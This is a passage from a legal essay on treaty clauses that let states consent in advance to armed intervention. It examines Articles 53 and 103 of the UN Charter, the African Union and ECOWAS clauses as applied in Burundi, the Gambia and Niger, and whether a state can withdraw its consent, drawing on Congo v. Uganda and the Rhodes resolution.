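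A better answer for supporters of the clause is that the target state has consented to the force. *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (Hathaway, Brower and colleagues, 2013) proposes that states agree by treaty to let regional organizations intervene if their governments fail to prevent atrocities. The paper acknowledges that Article 103 seems to bar states from avoiding the ban on force by treaty, but it argues that the target state's consent takes force within the treaty's terms outside Article 2(4). If that is right, the acting state breaches no Charter duty, and there is no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

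This reply succeeds only if the consent is still valid when the force is used, which Article 103 does not settle. If the target government's refusal cancels the consent, the strike violates Article 2(4), and under Article 103 the acting state cannot use the treaty as an excuse. If the refusal has no effect, the target state must rely on some other Charter duty that its consent does not remove. Article 53 may contain one.

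### Article 53 and enforcement action

Chapter VIII of the Charter deals with regional bodies and has three articles. According to Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, Article 52 is mainly about settling disputes peacefully, Article 53 governs enforcement, and Article 54 requires regional bodies to keep the Council informed. Article 53 of the Charter, which is unrelated to Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, bars regional bodies from taking "enforcement action" without the Council's authorization.

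On a wide reading of Article 53, enforcement action means any coercion of an unwilling state. Regional bodies would then need the Security Council's authorization even if the target state had agreed to the coercion in a treaty, because the rule also protects the Council's control over such action, and a state can waive only its own protection. On a narrow reading, enforcement action means only force that would otherwise violate Article 2(4), so regional bodies would not need authorization under Article 53 if the target state's consent were valid.

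*Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (ICJ, 1962) is the leading judicial discussion. In it, the International Court of Justice advised on a dispute over the cost of UN forces sent to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. Opponents argued that the General Assembly could not charge members for them because peace and security belonged to the Security Council. The Court answered that the Council's responsibility is primary, not exclusive, but that only the Council may order coercive action. The Assembly could organize peacekeeping at the request or with the consent of the states concerned. The Assembly had asked for a force to "secure" the end of hostilities, and the Court thought this word might have implied enforcement if the Assembly had not also required the consent of the states involved.

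The Court was interpreting the word "action" in Article 11, which concerns the Assembly, but lawyers apply its reasoning to regional bodies. De Wet (2014), in *The Evolving Role of ECOWAS and the SADC in Peace Operations*, takes enforcement action to mean coercive military action under Chapter VII and concludes that regional bodies need explicit prior authorization for it. She excepts self-defence, peacekeeping with consent, and military action requested by a lawful government. The last two assume that the government accepts the operation, so they offer little support for a clause that operates against an unwilling government.

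Castelar Campos (2020), in *Some aspects about the legality of treaty-based interventions by regional organisations*, takes more from the opinion, arguing that the affected state's consent keeps an intervention from being enforcement action and that a treaty can supply that consent. The opinion clearly treats consent as important, but it discusses consent to a force at the time it was deployed. The force was to enter Egypt with the Egyptian government's agreement and work with the local authorities. The Secretary-General also told the Assembly that a force set up to secure a ceasefire while foreign troops withdrew differed from one meant to enforce their withdrawal. A strike on a government that has refused to close its plant is much closer to enforcement in this sense.

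### Testing the narrow reading

The best argument for the narrow reading comes from economic sanctions. According to Castelar Campos, "enforcement action" originally included them, but in practice the Council treats only measures involving force as enforcement under Chapter VIII. He finds this sensible because states may impose economic sanctions individually, and he sees no reason to forbid them from doing so together. Harrell, who defended intervention clauses in regional treaties, applied similar reasoning to force. Hathaway and colleagues report his view that Article 53 restricts regional bodies only where the use of force would otherwise need the Council's approval. If one state may use force in another with that state's consent, a group of states may do so too.

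Konchak also distinguishes exceptions to Article 2(4) from exemptions. Force authorized by the Council is an exception, because it would violate the article without that authorization. Force under a separate treaty is exempt from the start, because the target state consented outside the Charter. He argues that only force in the first category is enforcement action.

The distinction is hard to reconcile with Konchak's own account of the Charter, in which UN members agreed to Council action in advance when they ratified Article 42. On that account, the target state has consented by treaty to Council action, yet everyone calls it enforcement action, so advance consent by treaty evidently does not stop force from being enforcement. Konchak has to say that it matters which treaty contains the consent, but he gives no independent reason why consent in a regional treaty should stop force from being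 enforcement when consent in the Charter does not.

The narrow reading would also leave Article 53 with little effect. Regional bodies act under treaties that their members have joined, so if a clause in such a treaty could exempt force from Article 53, the members could remove the Council's control by adding one sentence. The article would still cover attacks on non-members and operations that the regional treaty did not permit, but these would violate Article 2(4) anyway. According to UP College of Law's *Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes*, the drafters deliberately made the authorization requirement strict and meant to stop autonomous regional enforcement from becoming normal.

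Article 53 does contain one exception, reproduced in *Ch.VIII Regional Arrangements, Article 53* (Bröhmer, Ress and Walter, 2012). It lets regional arrangements take measures against the enemy states of the Second World War without authorization. An opponent of intervention clauses could argue that the drafters knew how to exempt force under a treaty when they wanted to. That argument is weaker than it seems, because those arrangements were directed against states that had not joined them and would have needed an exception on either reading.

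One difficulty for the wide reading is that it must not cover invited troops. A regional force that helps a government fight rebels uses a great deal of coercion, yet hardly anyone thinks it needs the Council's permission. Wippman, in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, calls the consent of a recognized government in control of its country a "clear alternative" to Council authorization, for regional organizations as well as single states. The wide reading can accommodate this because the state is willing. In the bombing case, the aircraft are there to impose a treaty on a government that rejects its terms, so the wide reading fits the ordinary meaning of "enforcement" better.

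A third group of lawyers accepts that such force is enforcement action but argues for an exception. De Wet cites Christian Walter, a German international lawyer, for the view that regional bodies keep a residual power to stop gross and systematic human rights violations when the Council does nothing. Supporters of this view trust that independent states deciding collectively will prevent abuse, and Walter suggests that the Council could halt a regional operation by resolution. De Wet answers that the exception contradicts the Charter's text, that the Council may have chosen not to act, and that a permanent member could veto the resolution. A permanent member could then use its veto to protect force already under way, instead of only to block permission beforehand, as Article 53 allows. Walter's exception is also limited to atrocities, so it would not cover a forbidden plant, even a dangerous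 one.

States have not applied Article 53 strictly, especially in Africa, where regional forces have sometimes acted without prior authorization. *To Condone or Condemn?* (2007), a study of this practice, finds that major international actors repeatedly tolerate departures from the rule while insisting that it has no exceptions. Such tolerance makes condemnation of a popular operation less likely, but it is poor evidence that states have accepted a different rule.

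### Whether a few states form a regional arrangement

Article 53 applies only to "regional arrangements or agencies", which the Charter does not define. Article 52 describes them as bodies for dealing with matters of peace and security that are "appropriate for regional action". De Wet infers from this that such a body should have the task of settling disputes peacefully within its own region. "Regional" usually refers to the area the members come from, the area where the body operates, or both. Regional bodies typically direct their activities at their own members.

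The word "arrangements" suggests that a treaty could qualify without creating a permanent organization. Twelve neighbouring states that agreed to inspect and, if necessary, bomb one another's plants might therefore form a regional arrangement, particularly if their treaty also provided for settling disputes. The geographical test would exclude a treaty among states scattered over five continents, or one open to every state.

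Whether the parties form a regional arrangement hardly matters under the narrow reading of enforcement action, because Article 53 then forbids nothing that Article 2(4) permits. It matters a good deal under the wide reading, because Article 53 does not expressly apply to parties that are not a regional arrangement, and they could claim to need no authorization as long as the target state's consent remained valid. The Charter would then restrict regional bodies more tightly than an improvised group of distant states. Its drafters can hardly have intended that, since the Charter encourages regional bodies and gives them a role in keeping the peace. An opponent of the clause can avoid this result by treating Article 53 as one application of a general rule, citing the ICJ's statement in *Certain Expenses* that only the Council may order coercive action. But that statement compared the Council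 with the Assembly, and the Court was not considering a treaty between states.

Parties outside a regional body also lack some useful arguments. In his 2006 report, Giorgio Gaja rejected general consent to intervention by another state, but he added, in a passage Castelar Campos quotes, that "a different view could be held" of regional organizations whose power to use force is an element of political integration among their members. Hathaway and colleagues regard a regional framework as desirable but not legally necessary. They expect neighbours to understand local politics better and to have more reason to act, but admit that the strongest state in the region may dominate the decision. A treaty about one type of facility involves little political integration, so Gaja's possible exception would probably not cover its parties even if they were neighbours.

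### The Charter as advance consent

Konchak's comparison with the Charter, whose members accept Council force in advance, also bears on whether a state can later refuse such force. Hathaway and colleagues note that a government cannot stop Council force by withdrawing its consent to the Charter just before an intervention. They concede that a regional treaty is not equivalent to the Charter, but say the principle is the same. *Collective Security* (De Wet and Wood, 2013) likewise describes collective security, whether regional or global, as a system that each participating state accepts.

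The comparison with the Security Council shows that a state can consent in advance, even in very general terms, to force that it later resists. The Charter names no facilities and lets the Council decide what threatens the peace. Opponents of intervention clauses must therefore explain how the Council differs. Butchard relies on the UN's purposes, but the Council's procedure and the Charter's membership also matter.

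The Security Council decides collectively, by a defined procedure, on behalf of all UN members. A clause that lets any party strike once it judges that another has cheated requires none of this. Drafters could partly remedy this. Koplow proposes that the parties to a nuclear disarmament treaty create a new body, without a veto, that could authorize force against a violator by a specified supermajority. He considers its legality "a close case" but thinks the parties could validly establish it. He does not extend this argument to strikes by self-appointed states or groups, which he calls "vigilante action" inconsistent with international law.

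The Charter also has nearly universal membership, so the target state, the states that attack it and the neighbours who might suffer from a wider war have all accepted the same body's authority. When a treaty has only a dozen parties, the neighbours may not be among them. This difference narrows as more states join, so the Charter would be a much stronger precedent for a treaty ratified by most of the world than for one confined to a few allies.

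The veto is the main reason to want an intervention clause, but it also reduces the risk that enforcement will start a larger war, because it prevents the Council from authorizing force over a major power's objection. Supporters of the comparison tend to overlook that the five permanent members accepted the Charter knowing they could block any action against themselves, so they never gave the advance consent that the other members gave. An intervention clause that bound a permanent member would therefore commit it to more than the Charter does.

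The United States proposed something of this kind in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for controlling atomic energy to the UN. States that broke their promises not to build atomic weapons would face punishment, and he insisted that no veto should protect them. Koplow treats the plan as an early attempt to get around the veto, though it never became a draft treaty. However, Baruch wanted to remove the veto from the Council's decisions on this subject, not bypass the Council, so the power to authorize force would have stayed there. Changing the Charter in this way requires ratification by all five permanent members, which largely explains the appeal of a separate treaty.

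In the UN Charter, member states allowed the Security Council to use force against them, promised not to use force against one another, and agreed that their Charter obligations would prevail over other treaties. Supporters of an intervention clause in a separate treaty cite the first commitment as a precedent, but the other two count against them unless the target state's consent to the clause remains valid after it refuses the intervention.

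## The intervention clauses of the African Union and ECOWAS

African states have gone further than any others in writing treaty clauses that allow collective intervention. The African Union (AU), which has 55 members, may intervene in any of them under Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000. A protocol signed in Lomé, Togo, in December 1999 gives ECOWAS a similar power. Just Security lists comparable clauses in treaties among the states of Central Africa and the Great Lakes region. In each case the power belongs to an organization that the target state has joined and whose procedures it has accepted. If states can validly consent to force in advance anywhere outside the UN Charter, they should be able to do so through these clauses.

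### How the clauses work

Article 4(h) gives the AU a right "to intervene in a Member State pursuant to a decision of the Assembly", its body of heads of state and government. The grounds are "grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". Svicevic (2020), in *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation*, traces the clause mainly to the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The UN Security Council had failed to act, and the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, had a policy of non-interference. The Assembly ordinarily decides by a two-thirds majority and may delegate its powers to another body. A fifteen-member Peace and Security Council deals with crises between Assembly meetings. No state entered a reservation to the clause when it joined.

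A coup is not among the grounds for intervention. In 2003 the AU adopted an amendment that would add "a serious threat to legitimate order". Libya had proposed a broader version that also covered unrest and external aggression. Two-thirds of the members must ratify the amendment, and Svicevic counted only thirty ratifications in July 2019. Some texts nonetheless treat it as law. The African Union's parliament publishes an online edition of the Act that incorporates changes from the amending protocol. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, quote the wider clause when they argue that the AU could have intervened in Niger after the coup there. That argument fails unless enough states have ratified the amendment since 2019, because nobody claimed that the coup involved mass atrocities.

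ECOWAS began in 1975 as an economic bloc, but it sent troops into the Liberian civil war in 1990, and in 1998 its Nigerian-led force reversed a coup in Sierra Leone. The UN Security Council had authorized neither operation beforehand, though it later praised both. According to *Military Intervention in the Gambia* (Svicevic 2018), the members adopted the 1999 protocol to give future interventions a firmer legal basis.

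Article 25 of the protocol lists the situations in which its security machinery applies. They include internal conflicts that threaten to cause a humanitarian disaster or disrupt regional peace, massive human rights violations, and the "overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government". The list also covers any other situation that the Mediation and Security Council, an ECOWAS body, may decide on. Article 10 allows the council to authorize "all forms of intervention", including military missions, by a two-thirds vote.

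Neither clause explicitly mentions armed force, and the word "action" in the Cyprus treaty led to a dispute for the same reason. Here, the surrounding provisions make it fairly clear that the clauses cover force. The Constitutive Act deals with political and economic sanctions in a separate article, and a later protocol created an African Standby Force for interventions under Article 4(h). The ECOWAS protocol also sets up a standby force, whose tasks include peacekeeping, humanitarian intervention and enforcing sanctions.

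The main difference from Cyprus is that no African state can act alone under Article 4(h), whereas each guarantor could under the Treaty of Guarantee. Article 4(g) also forbids members to interfere in one another's internal affairs. The African clauses are reciprocal, since every member is a potential target, whereas Cyprus gained no right to intervene in Turkey. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a state that joins ECOWAS also accepts the organization's judgment on whether a ground for intervention exists. In their view, an ECOWAS operation that broke the voting rules would violate both the treaty and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, unless the Security Council had authorized it. A group of members therefore could not act outside the procedure and still claim the target's consent.

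These safeguards are weaker in ECOWAS than in the AU. The last item in Article 25 lets two-thirds of a small council add new grounds for intervention. This is close to the general consent that Gaja rejected, although he allowed for a possible exception for regional organizations. A few neighbours also tend to supply the troops, and a vote restrains a powerful neighbour only if smaller members can safely vote against it. Nigeria did most of the fighting in Sierra Leone, and Senegal led the operation in the Gambia.

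### Authority to act or authority to ask

Neither text requires the Security Council's permission. The Constitutive Act mentions the UN Charter twice, in a promise to encourage international cooperation "taking due account" of it and in a provision on depositing the treaty with the UN. Some scholars think the drafters left out the Security Council deliberately because it had done so little during earlier atrocities. *La compatibilité de l'article 4(h) de l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, by Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala, argues instead, from the clause's wording, rationale and origins, that the drafters did not mean to challenge the Charter's system of collective security.

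Article 52 of the ECOWAS protocol requires the organization to inform the UN of any military intervention, in accordance with Chapters VII and VIII of the Charter. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that informing the UN is enough. But Chapter VIII includes Article 53, which requires Security Council authorization, so a promise to follow that chapter supports the need for authorization at least as well as it supports their reading.

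In 2005 the AU moved closer to recognizing the Security Council's authority over interventions. That March it adopted the Ezulwini Consensus, a common African position on UN reform. In it, the AU accepted that the Council should approve interventions to protect populations from atrocities, but added that in urgent cases approval could come "after the fact". The same month, a roadmap for the Standby Force stated that the AU would seek the Council's authorization for its enforcement actions, and that regional bodies such as ECOWAS would seek the AU's.

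The legal weight of these documents is disputed. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the roadmap is not binding and that the passage appears under a heading about political capacity. Svicevic observes that promising to seek authorization does not mean accepting a duty to obtain it, and that two later roadmaps dropped the sentence. Still, a non-binding document can show how members understand their own treaty. The political scientist Paul Williams, whom Svicevic cites, took the roadmap as a sign that AU members had accepted the Council's primacy. The Ezulwini position is harder to reconcile with the Charter, because Article 53 requires authorization for the action itself and does not mention approval afterward.

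Scholars also disagree about what kind of right Article 4(h) creates. Many treat it as advance consent, while others see it as an early African version of the responsibility to protect, the principle that outsiders should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Svicevic thinks the two readings are hard to combine, because intervention to protect people from their own government normally means coercing it. If the right to intervene comes from a responsibility to protect and not from the target state's consent, the need for Security Council authorization is hard to avoid. He gives more weight to consent. He also discusses Christian Wyse's proposal to treat such interventions as collective self-defence, but that right applies in response to an armed attack, and the crimes in Article 4(h) usually take place inside one state.

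As worded, both clauses let the organization itself decide to use force, not just ask the Security Council for permission. Whether member states believe they could use this power against an unwilling government is a separate question. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) contrasts Tiyanjana Maluwa, who ranks Article 4(h) as Africa's most consequential recent contribution to international law, with Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis, who think it means less than many of its supporters claim. The AU had not acted on the clause by 2022, so the evidence consists mostly of threats to do so.

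### Burundi, 2015–16

The AU came closest to using Article 4(h) in Burundi, where violence followed President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term. On 17 December 2015 its Peace and Security Council demanded that the government accept a peacekeeping force to protect civilians or face intervention under the clause. The AU also asked the UN Security Council for authorization. Burundi rejected the force. On 29 January 2016 the AU decided the situation did not warrant intervention, and it sent no troops.

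Burundi resembles the bombing case more closely than the Gambia or Niger does, because a government in control of the country refused intervention. Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, counts the AU's retreat as evidence that an organization needs the state's current consent even when a treaty clause provides for intervention. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, saying that there were doubts about whether the violence amounted to "grave circumstances" and whether force was the last resort, and that very few states criticized the AU's demand on legal grounds.

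Their account of the retreat is reasonable, since an organization does not disown a clause by finding its conditions unmet. The December ultimatum also supports their view, because the Peace and Security Council issued it on the assumption that the AU could act after Burundi had refused. But Article 4(h) reserves that decision for the Assembly, so the Council's threat did not commit the heads of state.

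The AU's requests for permission are evidence against the view that the clause is enough to authorize force. Asking Burundi made sense whatever the law, since peacekeepers work better with a government's cooperation. The appeal to the Security Council is stronger evidence, because an organization sure of its treaty right would not have needed it. The appeal also has a political explanation, because AU missions depend heavily on foreign money, which a UN mandate makes easier to raise. The European Union had put an estimated €2.7 billion into the AU's security structures since 2004. Svicevic concludes that the AU may not yet be willing to rely on advance consent alone, and the episode supports little more than that.

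### The Gambia, 2016–17

ECOWAS had threatened force over an election before. In December 2010 it warned Laurent Gbagbo, who refused to give up the presidency of Ivory Coast after losing to Alassane Ouattara, that it might use "legitimate force" to remove him. ECOWAS did not follow through, and UN and French forces moved against Gbagbo's troops the following April under Security Council resolutions, so the protocol was not tested as a legal basis for force.

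In the Gambia, Adama Barrow beat President Yahya Jammeh by about 19,000 votes on 1 December 2016. Jammeh conceded the next day, but on 9 December he rejected the result, and soldiers deployed in the capital. On 17 December the ECOWAS leaders resolved to "take all necessary measures to strictly enforce the results", wording that diplomats understand to include force. The AU's Peace and Security Council had used similar language five days earlier.

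Barrow took his oath in Senegal and appealed for help on 19 January 2017. A few hours later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2337, which endorsed his recognition as president and supported ECOWAS in its efforts "by political means first". The resolution did not authorize force, as the ambassadors of Uruguay and Bolivia stressed. Senegalese troops, with forces from Ghana and Nigeria, entered The Gambia that day and then halted for a last attempt at mediation. On 21 January Jammeh announced that he would step down.

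Senegal told the Security Council that ECOWAS was acting on Barrow's appeal, and Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the operation seems to have rested on his consent and not on the protocol. The troops waited at the border until he had taken office and asked for them. Niyo treats this as support for the view that present consent is necessary. It shows at least that ECOWAS wanted his consent and found it easier to defend. But a government with two legal grounds will usually cite the less controversial one, so this does not prove that members thought Article 25 worthless. Article 25 also did not clearly cover the situation, because Jammeh was a sitting president who refused to leave and there was no Barrow government to overthrow before 19 January. ECOWAS would probably have needed the article's open-ended final item.

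The December threat is better evidence for the clause. No president had yet invited ECOWAS troops, and the Security Council had not authorized any. If the threat was lawful, only treaties the Gambia had already signed could have authorized it. But ECOWAS did not clearly claim this. Svicevic considers several provisions the leaders may have relied on, including one in a 2001 protocol on democracy that obliges losing candidates to concede but provides only for sanctions.

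Most other governments wanted Jammeh to go, and the Security Council had backed Barrow, so no one had much reason to examine the legal basis closely. Claus Kreß and Benjamin Nußberger, whom Niyo cites, warn against treating the episode as a precedent for a general right to restore democracy by force.

### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew and detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Of the three crises, this one fits Article 25 best, because soldiers had removed an elected government. On 30 July ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened measures that could include force if the soldiers did not restore Bazoum within a week. On 10 August, after the deadline had passed, it ordered its standby force to deploy, but it did not invade.

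ECOWAS never clearly stated its legal ground. Svenja Raube, writing in Just Security that month, could only suppose that the members had Article 25 in mind. Niyo later described ECOWAS as relying on regional norms and treaty obligations. The threat is still the best evidence that West African governments believe the clause allows force. When ECOWAS issued the ultimatum, it had no Security Council resolution and no claim of self-defence, and Bazoum had not clearly asked for troops. Its leaders either thought that Niger's membership allowed them to use force or were willing to act as if it did. The second explanation is plausible, since a threat requires much less commitment than an invasion and may succeed without being lawful.

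Niger's junta called ECOWAS's threat aggression and said it would prosecute Bazoum for treason. Mali and Burkina Faso, whose military governments ECOWAS had suspended, said they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war against them. Both had joined ECOWAS and accepted its rules, so their response weakens any claim that members agreed on what the protocol allowed. But their rulers had also come to power in coups and might have been the next targets.

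The Security Council condemned the coup and called Bazoum's government legitimate, but neither it nor the AU endorsed the use of force. *Towards a Post-Exit Transitional Framework for ECOWAS-AES Relations* (2026), a report by the West African democracy network WADEMOS and the research institutes AGI and CDD-Ghana, describes ECOWAS as diplomatically isolated. It questions the legal basis of the threat of force because the situation involved no genocide, crimes against humanity or self-defence and nobody had authorized force. These are the tests of Article 4(h) and the UN Charter, but under Article 25 of the ECOWAS protocol a coup is enough. The objection therefore works only if the protocol cannot authorize force by itself.

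Political reasons can explain why ECOWAS did not invade Niger. Its members disagreed, two neighbouring states had threatened war, and experts warned that an attack could destabilize Niger and the surrounding region. A government certain of its legal right might well have stopped for the same reasons, so the decision not to invade is weak evidence that ECOWAS doubted that the clause authorized force.

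### Who could refuse on Niger's behalf

Lawyers who wrote about the crisis mostly agreed that the coup fell within Article 25. They disagreed about whether the junta's opposition mattered.

Buchan and Tsagourias call the junta's statements a "political gimmick" that did not end the state's consent, because a state can withdraw consent only by the procedure in the treaty. They describe the ECOWAS treaty as a kind of constitution that creates institutions with their own powers. On their view, a member's consent therefore lasts until it leaves and covers decisions nobody foresaw when it joined. They know of no state or commentator who has called the treaty void because of its intervention clause. Konchak's argument that a state can cede authority over the use of force supports the same conclusion.

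The constitutional argument is most convincing as a reason for ECOWAS, and not the accused government, to decide whether a coup has taken place. It is less convincing as a justification for force, because all the members had also joined the UN, whose Charter can be called a constitution at least as plausibly as their regional treaty and ranks above it.

Omar Hammady took the opposite view in September 2023. Buchan and Tsagourias cite him for the argument that the new regime's opposition withdrew Niger's consent, and Niyo lists him among those who think advance consent is valid only if the state confirms it at the time of the intervention.

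Raube's position lies between these. She treats Article 25 as sufficient until the state revokes its consent, and holds that any authority entitled to invite troops may also revoke that consent. If Bazoum was still president, he had apparently revoked nothing and the clause applied, even though ECOWAS had suspended Niger's membership. If the junta had become the government, its statements had probably revoked the consent. She mentions, without committing herself to it, a possible exception that would deny this power to rulers who have just overthrown an elected government. Niyo favours a temporary restriction of that kind, since otherwise soldiers could cancel the clause by carrying out the coup it was meant to prevent. He still concludes that the legality of ECOWAS interventions is uncertain without Security Council authorization or the present consent of a government in effective control.

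Much of this dispute concerns who represented Niger and has little to do with treaties. If Bazoum did, ECOWAS hardly needed Article 25, because he could invite its troops himself. But he was a prisoner, and in a *Washington Post* article on 3 August he asked the United States and the international community to help restore constitutional order but did not mention force. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that an invitation must specifically request force, so they can only suggest that his words implied such a request. An intervention clause is useful here because it records a specific permission that a captive president may be unable to give. This is a good argument for clauses against coups, but it does not apply to the bombing case.

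### The departure of three members

Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso responded to the crisis by signing a mutual defence treaty in September 2023 that created a rival bloc, the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS "without delay", although its treaty requires a year's notice. Their exit took effect on 29 January 2025. According to WADEMOS, AGI and CDD-Ghana, the three states had accounted for a fifth of ECOWAS's members, about 17 per cent of its population and more than half of its land area.

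According to the same report, the coup in Niger was the immediate trigger for these events. The threat of force was probably not the only motive for leaving, since ECOWAS had also imposed sanctions on Niger and suspended Mali and Burkina Faso. Still, governments that had come to power by force had an obvious reason to leave an organization that claimed a right to remove them. Article 25 would have given them less reason to leave if they had thought it plainly void, but the threat behind it would still have worried them. Whether leaving a treaty also ends the consent given in it, and how soon, is a separate question.

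The AU has kept its members but has not extended its powers. By 2019, little more than half of them had ratified the 2003 amendment. Svicevic interprets this as hesitation to accept a much broader ground for intervention, though it may be partly inertia, since African treaties often gather ratifications slowly. He finds the disuse of Article 4(h) harder to interpret, given how many conflicts the continent has seen since 2000. It may mean that the AU as an institution does not support a right to act without the Security Council, or only that it cannot pay for such operations without UN money.

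ECOWAS gained a broader clause than the AU and threatened to use it more readily, and three of the states most exposed to it left the bloc. An arms control treaty with an intervention clause would face a similar danger, because governments that intend to break the treaty have the most reason to fear the clause and can avoid it by leaving or never joining.

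## Whether a state can take its consent back

Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso escaped an intervention clause by leaving ECOWAS, which took a year. A government that expects an air strike within hours needs a faster way to withdraw consent. In the bombing case, it can object to this one strike without addressing the rest of the treaty, renounce the article on air strikes but keep admitting inspectors, or leave the treaty altogether.

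Under the law of treaties, an objection has no effect, because the objecting state is still a party. Renouncing a single article usually fails too. Under Article 44(1) of the Vienna Convention, a state that uses a right to withdraw must withdraw from the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. Leaving the treaty can end a state's consent, but usually only after months of notice. If these rules govern consent to force, the acting state keeps its right to strike a government that merely objects, and it can strike long before a notice of withdrawal takes effect.

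On the rival view, consent to foreign force differs from other promises, and a state can end it by saying so. An objection would then end consent to the strike as effectively as leaving the treaty would. The choice among the three acts would affect only what the state still owes the other parties.

### Why consent might bind

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from citing domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. These duties fall on the state, so a new government inherits them. Revolutionary governments have sometimes refused to be bound by earlier treaties. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Russia ii. Iranian-Soviet Relations (1917-1991)* recounts that the Soviet state declared all unequal treaties abrogated on its first full day in power, and weeks later pronounced the 1907 agreement that divided Persia between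 Russia and Britain "torn up and annulled". Within four years it signed its own treaty with Persia, with an intervention clause that it expected later Persian governments to honour.

In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court rejected Germany's claim that its sovereignty was too important to sign away. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. In March 1921 German officials stopped the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, at the canal's entrance. It was carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland. Germany argued that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and that no treaty could deprive it of a neutral's right to refuse such cargo. The Court treated the promise itself as an exercise of sovereignty.

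That reasoning counters the claim that a state can always take back consent because the matter touches its sovereignty. But the states that sued Germany asked for money, and the Court ordered it to pay France about 140,000 francs for the ship's delay and its detour round Denmark. The judgment establishes that Germany broke its promise, but it does not support the idea that the other parties had a right to enforce that promise themselves, for example by using a French warship to force the locks.

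### The Congo judgment

The leading case on withdrawing consent is *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*. According to *Intervention and Consent* (Lieblich 2011), Laurent Kabila took power in May 1997 with Ugandan help, and Ugandan troops continued to operate in the east of the country with his agreement, which was at first unwritten. On 27 April 1998 the two states signed a protocol agreeing to cooperate on security along their border. That July, Kabila announced the end of the Rwandan military presence and, with it, of "all foreign military forces in the Congo". Uganda replied that the announcement had not named Uganda.

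The International Court of Justice found the announcement ambiguous, but said Congo needed no particular form of words to withdraw its consent. The court found that Congo had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest, when it accused Uganda of invasion at a summit at Victoria Falls.

In paragraphs 46 and 47, the Court accepted that the protocol could reasonably be understood as continuing the permission for Ugandan troops to be in the border area, but held that it was not the legal basis of that permission. Because the permission was older than the protocol, the Court said, Congo could withdraw it at any time, "without further formalities being necessary".

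Supporters of binding consent can point to the word "thus." If Congo could withdraw freely because its consent came from an informal understanding, then perhaps a state that consents by treaty cannot. Opponents can reply that the protocol was a written agreement between two states, that it was still in force, and that the Court itself read it as extending the permission, yet never asked whether Congo had terminated it. Both inferences are reasonable, but the judgment supports neither strongly, because the Court did not need to decide what happens when a treaty is the only source of consent.

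Uganda also claimed that Congo had renewed its consent in the Lusaka ceasefire agreement of 1999, which set a timetable for foreign armies to leave. The Court rejected this, because a state that agrees on how an army will leave has not agreed that its presence is lawful. The ruling is about whether consent existed, and drafters can learn from it that judges will not readily find consent to force in a treaty made for some other purpose.

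The Security Council treated the matter much as the Court later did. Raube cites resolutions from 2000 and 2001 that called on Uganda and Rwanda to withdraw and treated their continued presence as a violation of Congo's sovereignty. The Council's own forces have a stronger legal basis for staying. When President Joseph Kabila demanded in April 2010 that UN and other foreign troops leave by mid-2011, the Council renamed the mission and extended its mandate to June 2011. The extension could accommodate Kabila, but the mission had Chapter VII powers and did not legally depend on his agreement.

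Whether the Court's reasoning applies to a case depends partly on whether the state gave its consent by treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. Lieblich contrasts the American landing in Lebanon in 1958, which followed an appeal by President Camille Chamoun to the American embassy and surprised the Lebanese army, with the 2008 agreement in which Iraq requested the temporary help of American forces. The Iraqi agreement is plainly a treaty. In Article 24, the United States recognized Iraq's sovereign right to ask its forces to leave at any time, although ending the agreement itself took a year's notice. The word "recognizes" suggests that the right already existed. A sceptic could answer that Iraq would not have needed the sentence if the right were beyond doubt.

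### The Rhodes rule and its reasons

Under Article 5 of the Institute of International Law's Rhodes resolution, a state is free to withdraw its consent, even if it gave that consent by treaty. Article 6 prohibits using military assistance to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The resolution covers only assistance, but opponents of the clause can extend Article 5 to the bombing case, just as they can extend the rule on fresh requests, by arguing that a government free to end military assistance should also be free to refuse an attack.

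A supporter of the clause can reply that a government that asks for help is the one that benefits, and it can normally give up that benefit. In an arms control treaty, the other parties benefit from the target state's consent, and they gave something in return, such as accepting the same risk themselves. This difference explains why withdrawing consent may wrong the other parties, but it does not settle whether they may still use force.

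The Rhodes rule is worded more confidently than the reasons behind it justify. In his 2009 report for the Institute, Hafner relied partly on the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which covers troops who stay in a country "beyond the termination of the agreement" that admitted them. He suggested that if this wording assumes a state can end a treaty on its own, a state must also be able to withdraw consent it gave on its own. But the definition does not specify how an agreement terminates, so it is equally consistent with the view that a state must follow the treaty's exit rules.

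His other reason is that foreign intervention interferes so deeply with control over territory, "a core element of the identity of a State", that the state must be able to revoke its consent. Germany made a similar argument about neutrality in the *Wimbledon* case in 1923 and lost. But Article 2(4) and probably jus cogens protect the right not to suffer armed attack, unlike the right to close a canal, and neither existed at the time of that judgment.

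The Institute's advisers mostly agreed with Hafner. Bennouna thought that a state free to give its consent must be free to withdraw it at any time, and that a treaty letting the intervening power act as it pleased would amount to a protectorate. The Croatian jurist Budislav Vukas linked withdrawal to a new situation arising. Reisman and Arsanjani thought the treaty's terms determine whether consent can be withdrawn. They are the best authority for upholding a clause that declares consent irrevocable, although their view comes from a brief answer to a questionnaire and assumes that intervention treaties are compatible with jus cogens.

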